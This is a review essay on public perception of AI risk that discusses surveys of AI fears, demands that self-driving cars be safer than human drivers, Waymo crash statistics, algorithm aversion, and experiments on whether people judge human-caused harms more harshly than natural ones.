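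Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. The complaint assumes that people can worry only so much, so more worry about one danger means less about another. In their experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that the warnings do not distract individuals, but weaker evidence about politics, because a legislature has limited time even if its voters can worry about both dangers.

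These results don't fit well with a simple dread account, in which people worry more about an outcome the more terrible it is. Perceived probability might explain the mismatch, since people may think extinction would be dreadful but is unlikely. In the German data, however, how likely people thought a development was had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (a correlation of 0.15 across the 71 statements). People may still have discounted extinction in particular, but this needs testing.

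One defense of the psychometric approach is that it compares hazards, and extinction and biased hiring are two possible results of the same hazard. That seems fair, but it means an average dread score for "AI" can't show which harms people have in mind. People who worry about AI may be thinking mainly of fraud or their jobs.

### How the wording changes the ranking

Concern about extinction is nevertheless widespread. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, which Our World in Data reported in November, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, because the poll does not show that people fear extinction most. Someone can be somewhat concerned about extinction and very concerned about losing a job. Opinion may also have shifted since the experiments.

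Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI fears entered the top ten in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh, just behind a general financial collapse. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before local opposition to data centres hardened.

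The other AI fears ranked lower. AI hurting the environment came just below high medical bills, which ranked 18th. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were in the top 25, but just below climate change. Marketplace summarized the survey as showing that Americans fear AI more than climate change. That holds for AI's effects on politics and the economy, but not for its effects on jobs and relationships.

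The same technology can rank third or somewhere in the twenties, depending on which consequence people are asked about. The two highest AI items also resemble other fears near the top of the list. People who already fear corrupt officials and financial collapse may well say they fear AI harming politics or the economy, but much of that worry could be about politics or the economy rather than AI. Including several AI items also gives AI several chances to reach the top ten, whereas a single item reading only "artificial intelligence" might have ranked almost anywhere.

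Wording may also explain some of the contrast between these results and the Italian workers' mild rating of generative AI, because the Italians rated a tool while the Americans rated harms. But the two groups also differ in nationality and occupation and were surveyed at different times, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the wording.

### Regions and groups

Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. An earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, by Kelley and colleagues in 2021, had a similar result. According to Brauner and colleagues, it found that worry was common in the United States, Canada and Australia, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. South Koreans stood out for stressing that AI is useful.

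A large cross-cultural study by Wang in 2025, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that individual differences shape people's views of AI more than culture does. Countries can still differ on average even though people within each country disagree widely. The surveys of excitement and nervousness did not use the classic scales, so they do not show whether Europeans are more nervous because they dread AI more or because they expect less benefit from it.

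Age and gender explain little of the disagreement within a country. Older Germans rated AI as somewhat riskier, but age and gender together accounted for only about 4 percent of the variance in perceived risk. Women saw AI slightly less positively overall than men did, but they did not see it as significantly riskier.

The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Germans who felt readier to use AI saw less risk in it, and the Chapman survey found that heavy users of AI worry less. Using AI may reassure people, but worried people may also avoid it. But Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Brauner and colleagues suggest that a more critical attitude could explain this.

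Rafe and colleagues instead looked for groups of people with similar patterns of answers in an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. Six of the questions were about how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, weaker human connection and job loss. Three more covered whether people were excited or concerned about AI in general, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone far enough.

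The largest group, with 43 percent of adults, mostly answered "very concerned" to all six questions about specific harms. Another 29 percent were even more alarmed, and 17.5 percent were mostly "somewhat concerned". The remaining group, roughly 11 percent, gave widely scattered answers and was the most likely to trust AI and be excited about it. Apart from this last group, people differed much more in how strongly they worried than in what they worried about. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgment. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, but the researchers rejected five because one group would have held only 1.5 percent of the sample.

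None of the nine questions measured AI's novelty or how controllable it seems, so the groups aren't evidence that either feature causes alarm. Some evidence about control comes from a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, which Brauner and colleagues describe. Participants felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies were driving, but this differs from the personal control that the original scale measured.

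The same Pew survey asked about road safety, and people who were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems. Speeding is a familiar danger, so AI's unfamiliarity can't explain this pattern. Rafe and colleagues take it as support for the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape what they fear across many domains. A general tendency to worry, or a habit of choosing the strongest answer, would produce the same pattern.

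The question comparing AI's driving with human driving was an exception to this pattern. People's answers depended on whether they trusted AI, not just on how concerned they were about it. General concern about AI may therefore be a poor predictor of whether someone will accept a driverless car.

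## Control over exposure and the safety demanded of machines

Older research suggests that people should demand more safety from a driverless car simply because the passenger has given up control of it. People who can refuse a risk normally take it only if the benefit seems worth it. Those on a ski slope, for example, are mostly there because they like skiing, and they can stay indoors when the snow looks dangerous. While skiing, they can reduce the risk with skill and care, or at least believe they can. People who live downwind of a factory can't avoid or reduce their risk without moving house, and most of the profit goes to someone else. Choice therefore tends to leave a risk with the people who gain from it, while personal control lowers the risk each of them expects to face.

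### Starr's thousandfold estimate

Starr plotted the risk of death from each activity against an estimate of its yearly benefit per person in dollars, then drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The curves were about three orders of magnitude apart, which is the basis for his claim that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

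Otway and Cohen found that Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave no more than about $100.

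Otway and Cohen also fitted new lines to Starr's own figures. Accepted risk rose with roughly the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. If the benefit doubles, the accepted risk grows about 3.5 times for a voluntary activity but 64 times for an involuntary one, so the gap between them shrinks by a factor of about 18, and the lines cross. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that three or four points are far too few to support a sixth-power law either. They thought personal control and the chance to avoid exposure did matter, but considered any numerical ratio speculative.

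Even a reliable gap between voluntary and involuntary risks would not show that choice caused it. Much of Starr's gap may reflect other traits that voluntary activities share, since they also tend to be familiar, to kill people one at a time and to benefit the person who takes the risk. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic agrees with Starr that people tolerate more risk from beneficial activities, but adds that voluntariness, familiarity, control, catastrophic potential and fairness all affect acceptance. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that involuntary exposure no longer helped predict dread once they accounted for such characteristics, and the 2013 regression even linked more control with more perceived risk.

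All of this work compared different hazards. Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison because the journey and the possible injuries can stay the same while the driver changes.

### Four or five times safer

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. Insurance Journal (2018) describes the respondents as a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin. About half judged traffic with human drivers and the rest judged self-driving traffic. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

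The researchers inferred how much safer people wanted self-driving cars to be, rather than asking them directly. They fitted a curve to each group's answers and read off the risk that a given share of people would accept. If half of one group accepts 10 deaths per million people from human drivers, and half of the other accepts 2 from self-driving cars, the second group is implicitly asking for cars five times as safe as human drivers.

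Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared the results.

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accepted this risk from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accepted this risk from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual risk at the time | 85 | 188 |

Averaged over a range of acceptance levels, the ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The researchers summarize this as a demand for cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

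The ratio is more useful than the absolute figures, which imply that human driving in China was about 90 times too dangerous for half the respondents to accept, even though people there used the roads every day. The ratio is also flawed, because the self-driving group read that such vehicles would handle daily transport in future. They were judging a change nobody could opt out of, so part of the extra safety they wanted may have been a response to losing the choice.

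In a further test, 120 South Koreans imagined riding in a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as an earlier group had found the risk of an ordinary taxi, with average ratings of 4.61 and 4.62 out of 10. This fits the survey, but the test did not include a taxi that was two or three times as safe, so the threshold could be lower. People still reported more fear and dread of the self-driving taxi than of the ordinary one (5.36 against 3.51).

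### Losing the wheel or distrusting the machine

A taxi passenger doesn't steer, whether a person or a machine is driving. If people demand more safety from self-driving cars only because they lose personal control, that extra demand should mostly disappear when the alternative is a taxi driver.

In two experiments by Liu, Wang and Vincent, students found the risk of riding in a self-driving car less acceptable than that of riding with a taxi driver, even though they would be passengers in both cases. The experiments involved 292 Chinese students and 273 South Korean students. Each student imagined one of the two rides and read that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. The Chinese students rated the acceptability of the risk at 4.71 out of 10 for the self-driving car and 5.44 for the taxi driver, and the South Korean students rated it at 4.01 and 4.57.

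The self-driving car provoked much more fear and dread, but these feelings had little relation to how acceptable students found the risk. Lower trust in the car's driving better explained the difference in acceptance. However, dread mattered more than trust to whether the South Koreans were willing to ride. So dread may keep someone out of a robotaxi without making them think its risk is unacceptable. The students rated trust, dread and acceptance in a single questionnaire, though, so the experiments can't show that distrust came first.

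American surveys found a similar gap between machines and human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 people how safe a ride would have to be, at minimum, for them to accept it. Some were asked about a self-driving car and others about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 percent fewer accidents than the average driver. At higher levels of safety, people were more willing to ride with the human than with an equally safe machine.

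Shariff and colleagues thought that people's opinions of their own driving might partly explain how much safety they demand of self-driving cars. A car only slightly safer than the average driver would be less safe than an excellent driver, and most people think they are excellent drivers. The median respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That question didn't let anyone say they were worse than average, so the researchers asked 896 people in a second survey what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 percent.

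In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car. The questionnaire could have caused part of this link, since someone who moves one slider to the right may well do the same with the next. To test the explanation directly, the third study told half of its 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they then placed themselves above 61 percent of drivers, compared with 73 percent for the other half.

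They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Overconfidence may therefore explain why people are choosy about who drives them, but this experiment gives little reason to think that correcting it would make them accept a self-driving car.

### What robotaxis have achieved since

When these researchers collected their data, very few people could have ridden in a driverless car. By June 2026, cars from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

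These figures come from the company itself, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

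Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than theirs in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Other companies don't publish the miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate the same rates for them.

For injuries, Waymo therefore already seems to meet the standard implied by the Chinese and South Korean surveys. Its record on deaths is harder to judge. The IIHS data contained no fatal crashes, but they covered only about 50 million driverless miles. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a car no safer than a human driver could easily have had none over that distance.

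Public trust has not risen as much as the safety record has improved. In an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey reported by Kelley Blue Book, 13 percent of people said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 percent a year earlier but below the 15 percent of 2022. Most people still have no experience on which to base their trust, as Batur and Pendyala found in early 2026 that about one in fourteen American adults had taken a ride. Attitudes can also differ from behaviour. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them said they would consider using it.

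Trains are a useful comparison because passengers have never driven them. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Giving up control of the car could explain the difference, but so could the fact that trains run on tracks. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving train, especially with a staff member on board. Passengers may want someone to be in charge, since a staff member gives them no more control of their own.

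### What waiting could cost

Suppose a government bans self-driving cars until they are five times as safe as human drivers. The cost in lives depends on how good the cars are in the meantime and how many people would use them. The following example assumes that:

- the country has 37,000 road deaths a year, about the American figure for 2018;
- self-driving cars would replace a fifth of all driving, which causes a fifth of the deaths (7,400 a year);
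- they would be twice as safe as human drivers for the first five years, four times as safe for the next five, and five times as safe after that, with or without a ban.

If the cars are twice as safe, they prevent half of the 7,400 deaths, or 3,700 a year. If they are four times as safe, they prevent three quarters, or 5,550 a year. Waiting ten years therefore costs:

(5 × 3,700) + (5 × 5,550) = 46,250 lives

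If the cars replaced only 2 percent of driving, the figure would be 4,625. A government can allow the cars and still find that hardly anyone will ride in them. The third assumption probably makes waiting look better than it is, since cars improve by driving on real roads. A report by the research organisation RAND Corporation, described by Shariff and colleagues, estimated that releasing cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years.

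Liu, Wang and Vincent object that early crashes could turn the public against the technology. In the same example, if the cars went on sale at once but a public outcry led to a ban after one year, they would have saved 3,700 lives by then. Once they were five times as safe, they would save 5,920 a year (four fifths of 7,400). If the outcry kept them off the road for more than about seven and a half months beyond the original ten-year wait, the early launch would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

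The case for an early launch is therefore strong only if the public will tolerate some crashes, and it may not. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, involving Uber and Cruise, damaged public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. A rule that demands proof of fewer deaths before launch has a different problem, because the proof would take billions of miles of driving, most of which the rule would prevent.

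### Algorithms that people can adjust

If people distrust machines partly because they can't influence them, a little influence might reduce that distrust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants forecast students' test scores, with a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether to use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They chose the model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

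Adjusting a good forecast can make it worse, but people who adjust it slightly usually still do better than people who ignore it. Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the test with online participants in 2023 and only partly confirmed the finding. They also found that letting people choose the type of algorithm to train made them more willing to use the result, but letting them choose its inputs did not.

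Participants in these experiments risked losing a small bonus rather than being injured, so the results may not carry over to robotaxis. If they do, a button that makes the car pull over could attract more passengers than a further cut in an already low crash rate. And if a tiny amount of control reassures people as much as a large amount, a company could mislead them by adding a nearly useless setting that gains their trust without making anything safer.

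### Chosen and imposed AI

Robotaxis expose pedestrians to a risk that only the passengers chose. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars struck animals in San Francisco, city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities. A vote would give residents a collective choice, but pedestrians who were outvoted would be no better able to avoid the cars.

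Other uses of AI differ in the same way. People who ask a chatbot for advice choose to do so, get the benefit and can ignore the answer. They are likely to tolerate a good deal of risk, and many will probably keep using chatbots while telling pollsters that AI worries them.

Workers can refuse their employer's scheduling software only by leaving the job, and much of the benefit goes to the employer. They are therefore likely to object more to this software than to the same program on their own phones. Sharing the savings with workers should reduce the objection if it is about who benefits, but a right to change their shifts should work better if it is about control. An employer could test this by trying each measure in different offices.

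A defendant can't opt out when a judge consults a risk-scoring program. Greater accuracy may do little to win defendants over, just as equal safety did not make students equally accepting of a self-driving taxi. A right to challenge the score should matter more to them, although a defendant who expects the program to be more lenient than the judge might welcome the program.

People have least control over AI that a rival state builds for war or cyberattacks. They can't refuse it or reduce the danger by being careful, they get no benefit from it, and it could kill many people at once. Almost every theory of risk perception predicts alarm in this case, so finding alarm would not help distinguish between the theories. Alarm also doesn't determine which policy people will support. Someone who fears a rival's AI could want a treaty to restrain both countries, or want their own government to build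 faster and with fewer rules.

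## The same harm from human and natural causes

Experiments on the human-origin effect keep the harm the same and change only its cause, as the taxi experiments kept the ride the same and changed only the driver.

Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to prevent or repair threats to public health and the environment. As they report in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, people offered significantly more when the threat had a human cause, "though the effect was not large". Across 16 issues, the average sums also closely followed simple ratings of how important each threat was. The researchers concluded that such sums express attitudes and are a poor measure of economic value. An extra ten dollars for a human-caused problem may therefore mean that someone is angrier about it, not that they would gain more from solving it. (The oil company Chevron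 funded the study, and a company that may have to pay for spills benefits if courts ignore such sums.)

In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that people judged the same outcome, such as a given number of birds dying in an oil spill, more negatively when humans caused it than when nature did. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical risk information. Both technologies are human-made, so that comparison can't show an effect of human origin, but it suggests that people's feelings about a hazard influence how they interpret new facts about it.

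### Ten matched pairs

Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. The misfortunes in each pair had the same outcome and severity, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. Participants said which they would prefer if one had to happen to them, and which was scarier, more dangerous, worse, more likely and more unfair. They could also rate the two as equal, so the counts below do not add up to 185.

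| Harm | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Preferred natural / artificial | Natural / artificial scarier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | Hiking | Car accident | 125 / 30 | 18 / 159 |
| Food poisoning | Organic restaurant | Fast food | 79 / 37 | 39 / 68 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning | Power line | 86 / 28 | 127 / 27 |
| Lung cancer | Genes | Smoking | 81 / 44 | 122 / 17 |
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach | Tanning bed | 136 / 13 | 35 / 76 |
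| Severe rash | Poison ivy | Formaldehyde | 131 / 9 | 14 / 146 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite | Stabbing | 114 / 26 | 21 / 140 |
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano | Power plant accident | 115 / 9 | 26 / 112 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heat wave | Carbon monoxide | 79 / 31 | 16 / 148 |
| Temporary paralysis | Dart frog | Nerve gas | 71 / 21 | 29 / 110 |

Students showed a statistically significant preference for the natural version in all ten pairs. Overall, they chose the natural version 56 percent of the time and the artificial one 14 percent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When Rudski and colleagues tested each student separately, 97 significantly preferred natural causes and none significantly preferred artificial ones.

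But the pairs are not well matched. An organic restaurant is as much a human business as a burger chain, and a stabbing is a crime while a dog bite usually isn't. Students may also have pictured a worse event in the artificial version, despite the instructions. Rudski and colleagues point out that people often hear about fatal car crashes but rarely about deaths on hikes.

They answer this objection with the lightning pair, in which students preferred lightning even though they found it much scarier than the power line. But in the power-line story, the victim steps on the line. In a second group of 91 people, 69 thought the victim was more responsible for the power-line burn, and 6 for the lightning burn. Some students may therefore have preferred lightning because they would rather be hurt by bad luck than by their own carelessness.

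### Feelings and blame

The affect heuristic offers a simple explanation of the effect. People feel better about nature than about industry, and they judge the harm by that feeling. Siegrist and Sütterlin found that the cause made no further difference to people's judgments of the outcome once the analysis accounted for their feelings in the situation (full mediation). That fits the affect heuristic, but asking how bad people feel about dead birds is very close to asking how bad the deaths are. The bad feeling could also come from blaming someone, in which case blame and feeling are two steps of one explanation.

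Fear does not fully explain this preference. Rudski and colleagues estimated that a student who found the two versions equally scary, dangerous and bad would still lean towards the natural one by 0.27 of a point.

The second group's answers are weak evidence against blame as an explanation for the preference for nature. In nine of the ten pairs, these people held a perpetrator more responsible for the artificial version, and in seven they felt more outrage about it. But they felt more outrage about cancer from genes than cancer from smoking, and about food poisoning from the organic restaurant, even though the first group had preferred the natural version of both. Across the ten pairs, the correlation between a perpetrator's responsibility and the preference for nature was only 0.17. The evidence is weak because there were only ten pairs and different people answered the two sets of questions.

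In a Dutch field experiment, *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP*, Bulte, de Zeeuw and colleagues found that people said they would pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than those caused by nature. Economists call this the *outrage effect*. The experiment gave no support to another possible explanation, that people pay more because they feel partly responsible for the damage, as many drivers might for polluted air.

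Outrage is a response to conduct, and it can depend very little on the size of the harm. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment in which people judged companies whose products had injured someone. People found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the injury was severe or mild, but they wanted harsher punishment when it was severe, so they had noticed the difference.

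### Prevention and tampering with nature

People may also think that somebody could have prevented a human-caused harm, or that it will happen again unless somebody acts. In a survey by Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999), *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, people saw natural hazards as much harder to avoid. But none of these experiments varied preventability while keeping the cause the same, so they can't show that this belief produces the effect. Rudski and colleagues came closest by asking participants which version was more likely. The answers followed no consistent pattern and did not correlate significantly with the preference for nature. That counts a little against the idea that people expect artificial harms to recur, although "more likely" could mean several things.

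The remaining explanation is unease about *tampering with nature*, the sense that people are interfering with something they should leave alone. Researchers including Sjöberg, the critic of the psychometric paradigm, found that people object to genetically engineered food in moral terms and call it unnatural.

Rudski and colleagues describe research on food and medicine by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people preferred natural products even when they read that the artificial ones were chemically identical. People also liked a natural product less after someone altered it, and even less after someone reversed the change. Reversing the change should have restored the product's appeal if people cared only about what was in it, so they seem to care also about how much humans have interfered with it.

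It's less clear that tampering with nature explains reactions to harm. Nuclear waste and modified crops fit the idea well, but a car crash doesn't involve much tampering with nature, and students still preferred the hiking accident. A chatbot doesn't alter a plant or a river either. Some people may feel that AI interferes with human thought or friendship in a similar way, but a questionnaire about genes and rivers wouldn't measure that.

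### Where the effect fails to appear

Axelrod and colleagues had 68 people rate the risk that five natural hazards and 28 technological ones pose to the natural environment. On average, participants rated the two sets about equally risky. They even thought the natural hazards had less impact on species and ecosystems than the technological ones.

This result is compatible with the human-origin effect because the survey asked a different question. It compared whole hazards, which do different amounts of damage, and the averages depend on which five natural hazards and which 28 technologies the researchers picked. An earthquake could seem as risky as a pesticide because people expect it to do more damage, even if they would judge the same damage more harshly when a pesticide caused it. The survey does show that human origin alone is not enough to make people rank technologies above natural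 hazards, so a regulator can't predict where the public will rank a hazard just from knowing that people made it.

A second Dutch study, *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus?* (Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, 2004), is harder to explain away. It found that people cared only about outcomes, not causes. Bulte and colleagues had asked people how much compensation they would demand, rather than how much they would pay. Paying to put a wrong right may be a way to express disapproval, while naming a sum to receive may feel more like a private transaction, although an angry person could easily demand more. The effect at least seems to depend on the form of the question, as one would expect if the sums express attitudes.

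### Bias and useful information

Siegrist and Sütterlin call the effect a bias because people evaluate equally bad outcomes differently. The label is fair if the question is how much damage was done, since a bird killed by oil is the same loss whether the oil came from a tanker or a natural seep.

But the cause can say something about damage still to come. In an invented example, two rivers each lose 1,000 fish, one in a heat wave and the other after a leak from a factory. Cleaning either river would save another 400 fish. The factory will leak four more times over the next decade if nobody acts, but a large fine would make its owners careful enough to cut that to one. If each leak kills 1,000 fish, the fine saves:

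(4 − 1) × 1,000 = 3,000 fish

Knowing that people caused a harm helps in choosing the remedy, but it doesn't make the damage already done any larger. The town can fine the factory but not a heat wave, so it has good reason to spend money on enforcement at the factory. It has no reason to pay more for cleaning the factory's river, since either clean-up saves 400 fish.

Blame is informative when the culprit could have acted differently and will face the same choice again, but much less so when the culprit has gone out of business or nobody could have foreseen the harm. The belief that a harm can be prevented is useful if true, and it can be true of natural hazards too, since a town can build a flood wall. Unease about tampering with nature may be a sensible guide to new interventions with unknown side effects, but it is hard to defend for a product that people know is chemically identical to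 the natural one.

There is also a moral objection to calling the effect a bias. Many people think being wronged is bad in itself, apart from the injury, and criminal law treats murder differently from a fatal accident. Someone who holds that view can rate a stabbing worse than an equally severe dog bite without making a factual mistake, as long as they don't believe the stabbing caused a worse physical injury.

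### AI has no natural twin

Lightning and power lines can cause similar burns, but no natural process can misread a scan or reject a job application. Every AI system is made by people, so researchers can't compare it with a natural version. They can replace the AI with a human doctor or recruiter, but that tests whether people judge a machine differently from a person who causes the same harm, and the harm has a human cause in both cases.

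Human origin could at most make people react more strongly to AI harms than to equally large natural ones. It can't explain why people worry more about one AI risk than another, since people built both the systems that write jokes and the systems that select military targets. It also can't explain why people react differently to AI than to nuclear power, pesticides or cars, since those are human-made too.

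Pandemics look like a promising substitute, because a virus can make people equally ill whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. In *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, Rosoff, John and Prager (2012) showed 600 people in the Washington and Los Angeles areas a simulated series of local news reports covering 15 days of a flu epidemic. The reports attributed the epidemic to terrorists, an accident in a medical laboratory or an unknown source. As the epidemic grew, people saw the flu of unknown origin as riskier than the flu caused by terrorists or a laboratory accident, and were most likely to say they would avoid exposure to it. But none of the reports gave a natural cause, so the study can't show whether a human cause is more alarming than a natural one.

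COVID-19 was a real case in which the origin was uncertain. In *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020) gave 1,071 Americans one of three news stories or no story. One story said the virus came from animals, another said it came from a Chinese laboratory, and the third gave both accounts. On a seven-point scale, people who read the laboratory story rated masks, handwashing and distancing as 0.26 of a point less necessary than people who read no story did. The animal story lowered the rating by 0.16, which could be chance. The two effects differed by only a tenth of a point, so there is little sign that a human cause in particular lowered the ratings.

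Origin was more closely tied to punishment. Each additional point of belief in a laboratory origin went with 0.63 of a point more support for making China pay or letting others sue it, and 0.22 of a point less support for funding research on animal coronaviruses. The published estimates imply that the laboratory story raised support for penalties by about 0.4 of a point compared with the animal story. Bolsen and colleagues don't test that difference in their main results, so it could be partly due to chance. Their laboratory story also named a foreign rival and mentioned biological weapons, and it might have had less effect if the laboratory had been in the United States.

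Antinyan, Bassetti and colleagues (2024), in *Narratives and opinion polarization*, used extracts based on real news coverage in a similar American experiment. Their laboratory story raised the probability that people gave to a laboratory accident from 21 to 33 percent, but on average it did not change their opinions on foreign trade, climate change or scientific progress. The story about natural origins did increase support for climate protection and trust in science. Trade, climate and science are only loosely connected to a laboratory leak, so the result doesn't rule out stronger support for laboratory safety rules, but it counts against the idea that a human cause sets off a general demand for action.

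Shreedhar and Mourato (2020), in *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*, tested how adding a human cause to a natural one affects support for conservation. Their 1,081 British participants each read one of four articles. One was unrelated, and another said that the virus probably came from wild animals. A third added that human destruction of nature helps such viruses spread, and the fourth also included the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. Only the third article clearly raised support for conservation policies, especially bans on the commercial wildlife trade. It also made participants feel more strongly that companies and governments were responsible for protecting wildlife. This looks more like a response to useful information than bias, since a trade ban could address the added cause.

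These pandemic studies measured fear, precautions, penalties and policies, which matter for regulation. None of them tested the human-origin effect itself, which is whether people judge the same number of deaths to be worse when humans cause them.

Terrorism serves here as a proxy for intentional misuse of AI. In *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, students in San Diego County read about an accident or an attack at a local theme park. Their reactions depended most on whether it was terrorism and how the harm came about, while the number of casualties made little difference. According to an article at Cato Unbound, Burns and Slovic (2007) used surveys and simulations to predict much more fear after a terrorist attack than after a technological accident or a natural disaster. Both results suggest that malice affects public reactions more than human origin alone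 does. If so, the public should react more strongly to a fraudster's use of AI than to an AI system's unintended error.

### What would count as a test

AI has no natural counterpart, but some of the harm it could do can also have natural causes. A storm can black out a city, and so can a faulty AI system that manages the grid. A researcher could tell four groups about the same two-day blackout, which killed 30 people, and give each group a different cause: an ice storm, an engineer's mistake, a fault in ordinary software, or a decision by an AI system.

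If people judged the deaths less harshly after the storm than in the other three groups, and judged those three alike, human origin would explain the reaction to AI. If they judged the AI blackout more harshly than the software fault, something about AI itself, perhaps its newness or autonomy, would be adding to the effect. If they judged all four alike, the result would be evidence against the human-origin effect for this kind of harm.

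The groups would have to be fairly large because the effect may be small. Shreedhar and Mourato calculated that they needed about 265 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. With groups that size, the blackout study would need more than 1,000 people.

To separate the explanations, the researcher could tell half of each group that investigators had found a cheap repair that would stop it happening again. Among these readers, the gap between the storm and the AI system should shrink if people react to human causes because they expect more harm, and remain if they are angry with whoever built the system. The researcher would also need to ask separately about paying for relief and prevention, because a human cause can be a good reason to spend more on prevention but not on blankets for the people without heating.

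Engineered viruses would allow a closer test of how people react to misuse. One group could read about a virus that jumped from bats, a second about the same virus made by a terrorist working alone, and a third about the same virus made by a terrorist with help from an AI model. Comparing the first two groups would show the combined effect of human origin and malice, and comparing the last two would show what AI adds. A fourth group would have to read about a laboratory accident to separate the effect of human origin from the effect of intent to kill.

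## Who is blamed when an AI system causes harm

People build every AI system, but some systems also choose their own actions, unlike a reactor or a pesticide. When one of these systems causes harm, people could treat it as a tool and blame whoever was using it, blame the system itself, or treat the harm as nobody's fault, like storm damage. Whom they blame may shape what they want from the law, because a court can order a company or a user to pay damages, but not a program.

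### Outcomes and intentions

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared reactions to people and machines that did the same thing. They wrote dozens of short stories in two versions, one about a person and one about a machine, and randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to one or the other. About 150 to 200 people judged each version.

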